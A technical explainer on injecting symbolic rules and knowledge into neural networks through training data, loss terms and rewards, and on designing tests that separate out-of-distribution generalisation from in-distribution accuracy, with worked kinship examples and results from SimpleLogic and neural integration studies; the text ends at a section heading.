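# Injecting symbolic knowledge through training data: methods, and the evidence that neural networks generalise better

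## Training signal, symbolic knowledge and kinds of generalisation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from data. Symbolic knowledge is knowledge in a form that a program can manipulate exactly: rules, constraints, or facts in a graph. One family of methods for combining the two uses the symbolic knowledge only during training. These methods add the knowledge as extra examples, an extra penalty, or a reward for correct answers, and the finished network runs without a rule engine. Researchers usually hope that this will help the network handle cases unlike those in its training data.

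### Learning from examples, targets and scores

Abu-Mostafa (1995) compared a neural network's parameters to the knobs and dials of a machine, using the example of a system that approves credit cards. The training data pair each past applicant's details (age, salary, marital status) with what happened after the bank gave them credit. At each step, the network predicts the outcome for one applicant from these details. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the recorded outcome, and an algorithm called backpropagation uses calculus to find the small change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. After several passes through thousands of records, the network reproduces most of the outcomes, and the bank can use it on new applicants.

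The training signal is whatever determines the direction of those small changes. In the credit-card system, it comes entirely from the records. Injecting symbolic knowledge means adding to the signal something that the records lack.

Large language models learn by the same mechanism. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After a long initial training on general text, their developers usually train them further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies a prompt and a target answer. The loss is the sum of −log p over the target's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so training pushes the model towards reproducing the answer word for word.

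Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards needs no target text, because the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines the score as a function v(p, y) that maps a prompt p and an answer y to a whole number from 0 to K. Typical scorers run unit tests on code or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method does not need people's preferences between answers, which the older RL from human feedback relied on. Somebody must still know the right answer or how to check one, and a set of rules is useful for this.

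Training needs a rule for turning scores into parameter changes, and many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. As *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes it, the algorithm normalises the rewards within the group, and the update favours answers that beat the group average. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answer more probable. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, so problems that are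 far too easy or far too hard waste computation.

Developers normally use SFT on demonstrations first, then RL. Slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* still describe SFT as a necessary foundation for the best performance. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, large amounts of RL with verifiable rewards were important in developing the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

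### A small family

Three people are enough to show what symbolic knowledge looks like. Ana is Ben's parent, and Ben is Cora's parent.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of head, relation and tail, such as (Ana, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, parent of, Cora). *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes a drawing of the graph in which entities are points and relations are labelled lines between them. One step along a line is a hop, so Cora is two hops from Ana. Wikidata, which covers general facts, and SNOMED, which covers medical terms, work the same way on a larger scale.

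A rule is an if-then statement that lets us draw a conclusion from premises. One rule about the family is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. In logical notation, this is parent(X, Y) ∧ parent(Y, Z) → grandparent(X, Z), where ∧ means "and" and X, Y and Z can be anyone. Applying the rule to the two facts lets us infer that Ana is Cora's grandparent, which neither fact states.

A constraint is a condition that every acceptable output must meet. Here, the constraint is that nobody can be both parent and child of the same person. It does not determine who anyone's parent is, but it rules out some combinations of answers, such as Ana being Ben's parent and Ben being Ana's.

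This knowledge can reach a network in five forms:

- As a text example: the prompt "Ana is Ben's parent. Ben is Cora's parent. How is Ana related to Cora?" with the target "Ana is Cora's grandparent."
- As an extra example derived from an old one: a dataset that already contains "Is Ana Ben's parent? Yes" gains "Is Ben Ana's parent? No", which follows from the constraint.
- As a loss term: if the network gives probability p to "Ana is Ben's parent" and q to "Ben is Ana's parent", training adds p × q to the loss.
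- As a reward: the model writes its own answer about Ana and Cora, and a program that has applied the rule returns 1 for "grandparent" and 0 for anything else.
- As a graph path: the two hops from Ana through Ben to Cora become the question "Who is the child of Ana's child?", with the answer "Cora".

Text examples, derived examples and questions from graph paths are ordinary training data that any training set-up can use. They are rule-generated data when a program writes and labels them by applying explicit rules, with no person or language model supplying the answers. A loss term requires access to the network's probabilities during training, but it does not need a label. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.4, the penalty is 0.36, and it shrinks if either number falls, so nobody has to know which of the two statements is true. The semantic loss, which is related to this product but more principled,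 starts from the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the constraint. A reward requires a program that can check whether the model's answer is right.

### Hints and compiled rules

The idea predates language models. Abu-Mostafa began publishing on "learning from hints" around 1990, and *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) gave it a general form. Let f be the function the network should learn. A hint is any property that f is known to have; formally, it is a set of functions that includes f. The paper's first example is oddness, the property that f(−x) = −f(x). To use this hint, one runs the current network g on both x and −x for some x and computes the error (g(x) + g(−x))², which is zero exactly when g satisfies the hint at that point. The average error over many such points, E₁, measures how badly the network violates the hint overall.

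The ordinary training examples then become one more hint, with an error E₀ of their own, and training minimises a weighted sum α₀E₀ + α₁E₁ + … over all the hints, where the weights α set the emphasis on each. Abu-Mostafa also pointed out that if one instead draws examples of each hint in proportion to its weight, the unweighted total error of the batch is proportional to the same sum. Adding a penalty and adding more examples are therefore more similar than they look, at least when both use the same error measure. Nearly thirty years later, Dash and colleagues gave a weighted sum of the same kind as the standard way to put domain knowledge into a loss, with one term for the task and others for constraints on the inputs, the outputs and the model.

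The points used for a hint do not have to come from real data. In the credit-card case, if the network approves one applicant, it should also approve another who is identical but earns more, and it can learn this as well from two invented applicants as from two real ones. Abu-Mostafa called such cases virtual examples. His review *Hints* (1995) described the whole approach as "tantamount to combining rules and data in learning".

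His group also trained networks to forecast the dollar's exchange rate against four major currencies, and injected a symmetry hint: if a pattern in the dollar's price history implies a move against the mark, the same pattern in the mark's history implies the same move for the mark. The hint raised profits consistently in all four markets. When the group replaced it with random information, performance fell back to about the level without a hint. A deliberately false hint made performance deteriorate rapidly. Without these comparisons, the extra training alone could have explained the gain.

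Two cautions from the 1992 paper still apply. Abu-Mostafa held that building a property directly into the network's structure gives the full benefit of the hint, and he offered his method for cases where this is not possible. A network can also satisfy a hint without having learned the function. In the family example, a network that answers "no" to every question about parents obeys the constraint perfectly but never identifies a parent. The quality of a hint therefore depends on how reliably small hint errors predict a small error on f.

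The computer scientist Henry Kautz has sorted neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic methods, into six types according to how the parts fit together. In AlphaGo, for example, a neural network evaluates positions inside a symbolic game-tree search. The most relevant type here is the one Kautz (2021), in *The Third AI Summer*, labelled "Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro". In this type, a rule A → B becomes an input-output training pair (A, B), and training "compiles away" the symbolic rules. His example was a network by Lample and Charton that learned to solve integrals from pairs of expressions and solutions. Kautz warned on the same slide that there is "no guarantee of correctness". A network can make mistakes even if it was trained on the output of a symbolic integrator that applies its rules properly and so is always right.

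The neighbouring type in Kautz's list uses rules as templates for structures inside the network. Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, distinguish the two types by whether knowledge is compiled into the network's weights (its parameters) or into the loss function. These names are a little misleading, because a loss term also works by changing the weights. The two types differ in the form in which knowledge enters the training signal. Rewards do not fit neatly into either type.

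Hamilton and colleagues also examined whether such systems delivered their promised benefits. They reviewed 59 studies of language tasks and counted how many of five benefits each study reported, including generalisation beyond the training distribution and transfer to new domains. In 2022 they concluded that "we are not there yet". The 23 studies that compiled knowledge into weights or loss reported 29.5% of the possible benefits, against 45% for the four studies that placed a network inside a symbolic reasoner. Little can be concluded from that gap, because the counts rely on self-reported results and nearly every study used a different dataset.

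### In-distribution accuracy and the ways test data can differ

For decades, the standard way to test a model was to split the available data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This gives in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Progress by this measure was fast. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. But models with excellent scores on random splits often turned out to rely on simple heuristics or memorised material, and failed when the test data changed.

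Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on examples that differ from the training data in a stated way. The difference must be stated because a network may handle one kind and fail on another. Hupkes and colleagues list six types of generalisation in their review of 449 papers, and some of these types, such as generalisation to new languages, have little to do with rules. Five differences recur in work on symbolic knowledge, and the family can illustrate each.

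| What changes | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chains (depth generalisation) | Grandparents, which take two facts | Great-great-grandparents, which take four |
| New combinations (compositional generalisation) | "Cora's parent's parent" and "Cora's employer's employer" | "Cora's parent's employer" |
| New wording | "Ana is Ben's parent" | "Ben calls Ana Mum" |
| New facts | Ana, Ben and Cora | Dev, Esi and Farid, with their relations stated in the question |
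| New tasks (transfer) | Questions about kinship | Questions about which of three meetings comes first |

A test of any one of these kinds of generalisation has to keep the relevant feature out of the training data. A test on new facts also has to state those facts in the question. If the question does not state who Farid's parent is, no rule can supply the answer, and the test measures memory instead of reasoning.

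Hupkes and colleagues also distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, from label shift, where the same input comes to require a different answer. The grandparent rule helps only under covariate shift. For example, the rule would be false in a registry that counts step-parents as parents but does not count a step-parent's parents as grandparents. A network that had learned the rule thoroughly would make more mistakes there than one that had never learned it.

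### Why people expect rules to help

A rule holds for cases nobody sampled. In a town of 1,000 people there are about 997 million ways to pick an X, a Y and a Z in order, and any dataset of real questions will cover a tiny fraction of them. The grandparent rule determines what follows from the parent facts in every one. It also applies to cases that no natural dataset would contain, such as a chain of twelve generations, and a program can generate as many of these as anyone wants. Abu-Mostafa made the same point about exchange rates, where real price history is short but the symmetry hint can supply virtual examples from price patterns that never occurred.

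The weak point in the argument is that the network never receives the rule itself, only a finite number of its consequences or a penalty computed at a finite number of points. Many different functions are consistent with all of these. For example, a network could learn to answer "grandparent" whenever a prompt contains two sentences with the word "parent". It would answer questions like the one about Ana and Cora correctly. But given the statements that Ana is Ben's parent and that Ana is Cora's parent, it would call Ana Cora's grandparent, although the second statement gives the correct answer. Training would penalise this shortcut only if the training signal covered such a case.

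What counts as success is also ambiguous. If the rule-generated data include chains of twelve generations, a test on chains of twelve is no longer out of distribution, and a better score there means that the new examples filled a gap in the old ones. This can be useful, and may be all a developer needs in practice. But it is a weaker result than a network training on chains of up to three and then answering correctly at twelve, because only that result gives any reason to expect the right answer at thirteen.

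## Setting up a test that separates wider generalisation from ordinary accuracy

Developers should first decide which questions the model must answer without having trained on anything like them, and then write a generator that leaves those questions out. Those who generate the training data first usually end up testing on a random sample of the generator's output, which measures only in-distribution accuracy. If the generator has already covered every case, they have to delete data and retrain the model to hold some cases out for testing.

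Two experiments show how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. In both, explicit rules produced the labels and the network scored almost perfectly on random held-out questions.

### Logic puzzles that BERT solved by counting

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained the language model BERT on a set of puzzles they named SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts (Alice is happy), some rules (anyone happy and cautious is sad) and a query (is Alice sad?). The answer is true if the facts and rules prove the query, and false otherwise. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. A puzzle contains 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. Its depth, which for a true query is the number of steps in the shallowest proof, runs from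 0 to 6.

BERT was large enough to solve these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues showed this by working out by hand a set of parameters that makes it run forward chaining, the standard algorithm for such puzzles. The algorithm starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Each layer performs one step, and the hand-built version solves every puzzle up to depth 10. The experiment therefore tested whether training would find a perfect solution that was known to exist.

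The training puzzles come from two sampling schemes, because drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles is useless when more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Rule-priority sampling picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, chooses a query and computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-priority sampling first marks each adjective true or false at random, then draws facts and rules that agree with those labels. Either scheme can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, and a puzzle's correct answer doesn't depend on which scheme produced it, so switching schemes changes only how likely each puzzle is to appear, which is pure covariate shift.

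Each scheme supplied 560,000 puzzles, 80,000 for each depth. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. The last row uses a slightly altered label-priority scheme, in which queries tend to have more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
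| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

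Random guessing scores 50% on these questions. The model trained on label-priority puzzles was almost perfect on that kind but little better than chance on two-step puzzles of the other kind. Training on both kinds seemed to fix the problem, but it returned under the altered scheme.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to what they call statistical features, properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable query unprovable, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have true queries. About half the queries were true in rule-priority puzzles with 38 rules, rising to 92.7% in those with 80. To test whether BERT used this, they built a balanced set in which the answer was true half the time at every rule count up to 80. The original rule-priority model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on balanced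 puzzles of depth 6. A new model trained on the balanced set reached 68.1% on label-priority puzzles of that depth, compared with 57.3% for the original.

So the rule count accounted for some of the damage, and balancing it helped a little. Removing every such feature would be much harder. Balancing the rule count alone meant generating ten times as many puzzles and throwing most of them away, and features can also combine to predict the answer. The query was true in 90.8% of rule-priority puzzles with exactly 15 facts, and in 99.1% of those that also had a particular average rule length and number of rules. Balancing this one combination would take at least 55 times as many puzzles. Because nobody can remove every shortcut from a dataset, the test has to come from another source.

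BERT outputs only a verdict, and a model that writes out its reasoning might do better. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment and saw the same pattern, with the rule-priority model scoring 50.0% on label-priority puzzles of depth 6. They then trained BART, a text-generating model of similar size, to write a whole proof before its answer. After label-priority training, BART averaged 80.6% on rule-priority puzzles, against 75.0% for BERT. After rule-priority training, however, it averaged 75.2% on label-priority puzzles, against 84.7% for BERT.

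In their third design, BART chose only the next rule to apply. An ordinary program applied the rule, added the conclusion to the puzzle and returned the updated puzzle to BART for the next step. This system scored above 99.8% for every pairing of training and test scheme. It uses a symbolic program at run time, so it is not a training-only method. It also had many more training examples, one for each proof step, so its higher accuracy could come from the smaller task, the extra data or both. Still, BART generalised across sampling schemes when it chose one applicable rule at a time, but not when it wrote the whole proof at once.

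BERT and BART are far smaller than the models of 2026, so these accuracies don't show the limits of current systems. The measurement problem, however, does not depend on model size. A model trained on perfectly labelled puzzles of every depth achieved a near-perfect score on held-out puzzles without learning the rules.

### A network that learned to integrate

Kautz's example of rules compiled into a network has a similar history. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a network to read a function and write its integral. They produced the tens of millions of function–integral pairs they needed in three ways. The forward generator makes a random function and uses SymPy, a free computer algebra program, to integrate it, keeping the pair if SymPy succeeds. The backward generator differentiates a random function, which is always possible, and uses the derivative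 as the question and the original function as the answer. The third generator applies integration by parts to known integrals.

The network's first answer was correct for 93.6% to 98.4% of held-out questions, depending on the generator. A program can check an answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the question. When the network produced 50 candidate answers and any correct one counted, the range was 96.2% to 99.7%. On 500 questions from the backward generator, the network's first answer was correct 98.4% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the commercial program Mathematica, which had 30 seconds per question.

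That comparison makes the network look somewhat better than it is. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) points out that it counts a timeout the same as a wrong integral, and that only the networks returned wrong integrals. The test questions also came from a generator used to produce the network's training data.

Lample and Charton also tested networks on questions from a generator they had not been trained on. A network trained only on forward data solved 17.2% of backward questions, even with 50 attempts at each. One trained only on backward data solved 27.5% of forward questions. The backward generator produces long questions with short answers, averaging about 70 and 21 tokens, while the forward generator produces short questions with long answers, averaging about 19 and 50. Lample and Charton thought the backward-trained network had learned that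 integration tends to shorten an expression. It failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). However, the forward-trained network solved some integrals that SymPy, the source of its training answers, could not, so it had learned more than to reproduce SymPy's successes.

Even the ordinary accuracy score had a weakness, because the test questions overlapped with the training questions. Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, replaced every number in the three datasets with a placeholder, ignored plus and minus signs, and looked for each test question among the training questions. Only 75% of the backward test questions, 35% of the forward ones and 24% of the integration-by-parts ones had no match. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, suggest that this may count as data leakage, meaning that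 the training data already contain information about the test answers.

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) then tested the published network trained on all three generators, changing one property of the test at a time.

The first test varied the coefficients within a range the training data covered. The network's first answer was wrong for 28.2% of functions of the form a·cos(bx) and 45.5% of those of the form a·x⁴². For example, it integrated 26x⁴² correctly, but for 88x⁴² it returned 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³.

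To test combinations, they added together functions that the network could already integrate one by one. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a network that had learned this rule should rarely fail. They used validation problems short enough to keep the sums within the training lengths. The failure rate was 15.0% for sums of two problems and 79.2% for sums of four. For sums of two powers of x, it was 84.9%.

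The size test used Lample and Charton's own generator, with the limit on the number of operators raised above the 15 used in training. The model's first answer was wrong 1.6% of the time on problems with up to 15 operators, 10.7% at 20 operators, 37.1% at 30 and 59.2% at 35.

Allowing the network 50 candidate answers cut its failure rate to 10.6% on a·cos(bx), but only to 70.8% on sums of two powers. Better search would not have fixed most of its errors on forward validation problems, because in 91.6% of them the network gave its wrong first answer a higher probability than the known correct one.

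A single figure for "out-of-distribution accuracy" would have hidden these differences. The same network was nearly reliable on slightly larger problems, weak on new coefficients, and failed almost completely on some sums.

### Naming the shift and holding it out

The first step is to write one sentence stating what changes between training and test and what stays the same. For the kinship example, it might be: "Training questions use one to three facts, test questions use four to six, and the names, wording and answer format are the same." Both parts need equal care, because if the longer questions also contain unfamiliar names, the test cannot show whether the extra facts or the names caused a failure.

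The next step is to design the split between training and test questions around that sentence. A random split will not work. The table gives one split for each common shift, with a typical mistake that would spoil it.

| Shift | Leave out of all training data | How the held-out matter gets back in |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Every question that needs more than three facts | A "six-fact" question includes a fact that gives most of the answer, so two steps are enough |
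| Combination | Chosen pairs of relations, such as "parent's employer", while each relation appears in other pairs | The pair returns as a synonym, such as "her mother's boss" |
| Vocabulary | Chosen words and sentence patterns | A language model paraphrases the training text and uses them |
| Entity | Every fact and question about chosen people | A held-out person appears in a training fact as somebody else's child |
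| Task | A whole task, such as putting meetings in order | A general instruction dataset in the same training run contains scheduling problems |

A solver should measure depth as the length of the shortest proof of each question, as Zhang and colleagues did. Counting sentences is unreliable because a puzzle can contain any number of irrelevant facts. For entities, the developer should assign each person to training or test before writing any questions, because dividing finished questions almost guarantees that the same person appears in both. Invented names are safer than real ones, since a pretrained language model may have been trained on text about the real ones.

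The shifted test needs an in-distribution counterpart with the same format and scoring, so that the two scores can be compared. Scoring a deliberately crude baseline on both tests is also useful. On a true-or-false test, such a baseline might answer "true" whenever a puzzle has more than 40 rules. If it scores 70%, a model's score of 75% is very little evidence of wider generalisation.

Developers should hold back one more test until the end. Zhang and colleagues' mixed-training model would have appeared to generalise if they had tested it only on the two original sampling schemes. If a developer inspects failures on the shifted test and writes new training examples to fix them, that test becomes a training target and can no longer measure wider generalisation.

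### Controls that rule out duller explanations

If a developer adds 50,000 rule-generated examples and accuracy on the shifted test rises, the rules may have caused the improvement, but several more ordinary factors would have the same effect.

The model may have improved simply because it trained for longer. A matched-budget control accounts for this by training a comparison model on ordinary data for the same number of tokens and steps. Comparing against the untouched starting model is easier, but it doesn't account for the extra training.

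The model may also have learned how to present its answers. If the scorer looks for the answer on the last line, a model that starts putting it there gains points without reasoning any better. A format-only control keeps the same prompts and answer layout but removes the knowledge. When the model is trained with rewards, for example, the program can give a point for any answer in the right place, correct or not.

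A third control keeps the form of the injected knowledge but makes its content false. For a knowledge graph, one can reconnect the triples at random, so that each person still has a parent but the wrong one. For rules, one can shuffle the conclusions. Any gain that remains after shuffling did not come from the particular facts or rules. However, shuffled facts may make a model worse, as a false hint did to Abu-Mostafa's currency forecasts, and the real knowledge then looks more useful than it is. True but irrelevant knowledge, such as chemistry facts for a kinship test, gives a fairer baseline. Running both controls is safer.

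The fourth control sets a ceiling by training directly on the target task, using the same budget for examples from the shifted test's distribution. If direct training reaches 95%, injected rules reach 68%, and target examples are easy to produce, a developer who only wants the task done should train on target examples. Lample and Charton's results include an unplanned version of this control. Adding integration-by-parts data to backward data raised accuracy on forward questions from 27.5% to 56.1%, which is evidence of generalisation to a different generator. Adding forward data as well raised accuracy to 94.3%, but this is only a rough ceiling because it also added 20 million training examples.

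### Checking for leakage between generator and test

Piotrowski and colleagues' check for overlap between training and test questions takes an afternoon and works for most rule-generated data. It replaces details that should not matter, such as names and numbers, with placeholders, and puts the facts in a fixed order so that two puzzles with the same facts shuffled look identical. The researcher then counts the test questions that also appear in training and scores the model separately on the rest. On a separate set of algebra problems, Piotrowski and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of test questions were training questions with the variables renamed, and removing them lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

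Which parts of a question to mask when checking for leaks depends on the shift being tested. An entity test puts new people into old structures, so masking the names will turn up many harmless duplicates. The leak in that case is a person who appears in both the training and test data. In a combination test, a question that repeats a pair of relations from training is a leak even if its names are new.

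Masking cannot detect patterns that the generator produces in both halves of the data, such as the answer lengths in the integration data, but a test from a different source can. Zhang and colleagues changed the sampling scheme, which takes almost no extra work. Questions from users are even better. Barket and colleagues recommend the in-house test suite of Maple, another commercial algebra program, which grew partly out of customers' bug reports and feature requests. It holds 8,174 integrals of the right type, far too few to train a large network but plenty for a test.

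### How big a gain has to be

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both start at 90% accuracy in-distribution and 55% on a shifted test. After one kind of injection, A scores 95% in-distribution and 55% on the shifted test. After another, B scores 90% and 68%.

Model A halved its errors on familiar questions but did not improve on the others, while Model B improved only on questions that differ from training, by 13 points. A developer who wants wider generalisation should prefer B, but a single pooled test can rank A first. If 80% of the pooled questions are familiar, A scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87.0% and B scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 68 = 85.6%.

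Scores also vary by chance. If a model has a true accuracy of p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy, its typical distance from the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50% accuracy with 500 questions, this is √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points. The difference between two models' scores includes the uncertainty of both. When the scores are 55% and 68%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, so model B's gain is more than four standard errors and chance is a poor explanation. A rise from 55% to 58% is less than one standard error. For a true gain of that size to equal two standard errors, each model would need about 2,200 questions.

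Giving both models the same questions makes the test more sensitive, because only the questions on which they disagree matter. Suppose the new model gets 40 questions right that the old one got wrong, and gets 25 wrong that the old one got right. The net gain is 15 questions out of 500, or 3 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, the standard error of that difference would be √(40 + 25) ≈ 8 questions, so the gain is almost two standard errors, which is still fairly weak evidence.

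Results should be reported at each level of difficulty, because an average can hide poor accuracy on harder questions. In the replication by Enström and colleagues, the rule-priority BERT averaged 84.7% on label-priority puzzles but scored only 50.0% at depth 6. Spreading 500 questions over seven depths leaves about 71 for each, with a standard error near 6 points, so each depth should have at least 500.

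These formulas account only for chance in the choice of test questions. Results also vary with training, which starts from random numbers and uses the data in random order. Zhang and colleagues measured 66.9% for the label-priority BERT on one-step rule-priority puzzles. Enström and colleagues, with the same settings and random seeds but half as many puzzles, measured 92.5%. They attribute such differences to factors like hardware, and the smaller dataset may have contributed. The 26-point gap is larger than most reported gains from injected knowledge. A comparison therefore needs several training runs for each condition and should report the spread between runs alongside the average.

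The controls then show how much of a gain to credit to the rules. Suppose that on 500 shifted questions the starting model scores 55%, the matched-budget control 57%, the format-only control 58%, the scrambled-knowledge control 60%, and the model trained on the real rules 68%. The total gain is 13 points, but only the gain over the scrambled-knowledge control, about 8 points with a standard error of 3, depends on the rules being true.

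### How seldom researchers have run such tests

Evidence of wider generalisation was rare in the 59 language studies that Hamilton and colleagues reviewed in 2022. According to the review, every study reported performance on par with its benchmark or above it, but only 15 reported out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation and 12 reported transfer to new domains. Among the 23 studies that compiled knowledge into weights or loss, nine reported OOD generalisation and seven reported transfer.

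These counts are self-reported too, and a "no" can mean either that a system failed a shifted test or that it was never given one. Outsiders could seldom determine which, since more than 80% of the studies lacked either source code or details of the computing set-up.

A later review by Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that testing habits had not improved much. They started from 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024 at leading venues, mainly in language and vision. They describe a trend towards synthetic datasets and toy tasks tailored to the strengths of each new method, and they left such results out of their comparisons. They also found that papers using the same baseline models on WN18RR, a standard test of predicting missing links in a knowledge graph, reported substantially inconsistent results, which is a good reason to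 rerun a baseline rather than copy its score from another paper. Synthetic tests such as SimpleLogic can still be useful, but a synthetic test is weak when its designer has arranged it so that the new method can hardly fail.

The question was still open in November 2026. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) treat better OOD generalisation as a hypothesis with some encouraging results in structured settings. Neural Logic Machines, which build logical operations into the network's architecture, generalised from small sorting and graph problems to larger ones. Joint training of neural and symbolic parts beat purely neural baselines on additions with more digits than in training, and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks. These are all tests of size or depth in closed puzzles with exact rules, and Neural Logic Machines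 do not inject knowledge through the training signal. Marra and colleagues call for tests that establish when such structure helps, and how much the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge remaining valid in the new setting.

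## Generating worked text examples from logical rules

The simplest way to inject rules is to write a program that makes up questions, answers them by applying the rules, and prints each question with its working. The model then trains on these examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. As long as the program has no bugs, the working contains no logical errors, and the developer can generate as many examples as the budget allows.

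### Building one item

Take Ana, Ben and Cora again, add Cora's daughter Dina, and give the generator three rules:

- A mother is a parent.
- The parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent.
- The grandparent of someone's parent is that person's great-grandparent.

The developer has to decide whether the prompt will state these rules. If it does, the model practises applying the rules it is given, and may become able to apply unfamiliar rules too. If it doesn't, the model has to store the kinship rules in its parameters, which helps mainly with kinship. All the experiments below except those on geometry state every rule in the prompt, so they inject the logic of using rules, such as modus ponens, which derives G from F and "if F, then G".

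The generator then needs a proof. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, started this line of work with the RuleTaker dataset. Their program wrote random facts and rules and used a solver to find what followed from them. Such a program is easy to build, but the developer can't fix in advance how long the proofs will be or which kinds of deduction they will use. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, build the proof first, as a tree with the conclusion at the top. A forward step adds a rule that uses the current conclusion as a premise. A backward step takes a premise at the bottom and adds a rule that concludes it.

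Suppose the program starts with the grandparent rule. A forward step can put the great-grandparent rule on top, because that rule needs a grandparent as one of its premises. A backward step can then put the mother rule under the premise "Cora is Dina's parent". With the names filled in, the tree looks like this:

```
Ana is Dina's great-grandparent
├── Ana is Cora's grandparent
│   ├── Ana is Ben's parent
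│   └── Ben is Cora's parent
└── Cora is Dina's parent
    └── Cora is Dina's mother
```

The proof takes three steps and has a depth of two, where depth is the length of the longest chain from a fact to the conclusion. More forward steps make the proof tree deeper, and more backward steps give it more branches.

A prompt containing only the facts the proof needs would be too easy, since the model could use everything in it. The program therefore adds distractors, facts and rules that play no part in the proof. Morishita and colleagues make them resemble the real ones. For example, the rule (A ∧ B) → C might come with the distractor (A ∧ C) → B. In the family, "Ana is Eli's parent" and "Eli is Finn's parent" are good distractors because they support a true but useless conclusion, that Ana is Finn's grandparent. "Ana is Cora's grandparent" would be a bad one because it states a step the model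 should derive. Running a solver over the complete list of facts detects distractors like this.

So far the answer is always "proved". The program makes a "disproved" item by negating the conclusion and asking whether Ana is *not* Dina's great-grandparent. It makes an "unknown" item by deleting a fact the proof needs, such as "Ben is Cora's parent", then running the solver again to check that the distractors don't allow another proof.

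Each answer should appear equally often at every depth. If every question containing "not" came from the negation step, a model could learn to guess the answer from that word. To prevent this, the rules should include some with negative conclusions, such as "a great-grandparent is never also the parent", so that the program can produce provable statements containing "not". Deleting a fact makes items whose answer is "unknown" one sentence shorter than the others, so they need an extra distractor sentence to match their length.

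Templates then turn the logic into English. "Ana is Ben's parent" can also appear as "Ben is Ana's child", and the program shuffles the sentences so that their order reveals nothing. The finished item looks like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | (1) Ben is Cora's parent. (2) Eli is Ana's child. (3) A mother is a parent. (4) Cora is Dina's mother. (5) The parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent. (6) Eli is Finn's parent. (7) The grandparent of someone's parent is that person's great-grandparent. (8) Ben is Ana's child. Is Ana Dina's great-grandparent? |
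| Target | (9) Ana is Cora's grandparent, from 1, 5 and 8. (10) Cora is Dina's parent, from 3 and 4. (11) Ana is Dina's great-grandparent, from 7, 9 and 10. Answer: proved. |

Only the target should count towards the loss. If the prompt counted too, the model would also learn to make up facts about Eli and Finn.

### Choosing the deduction rules

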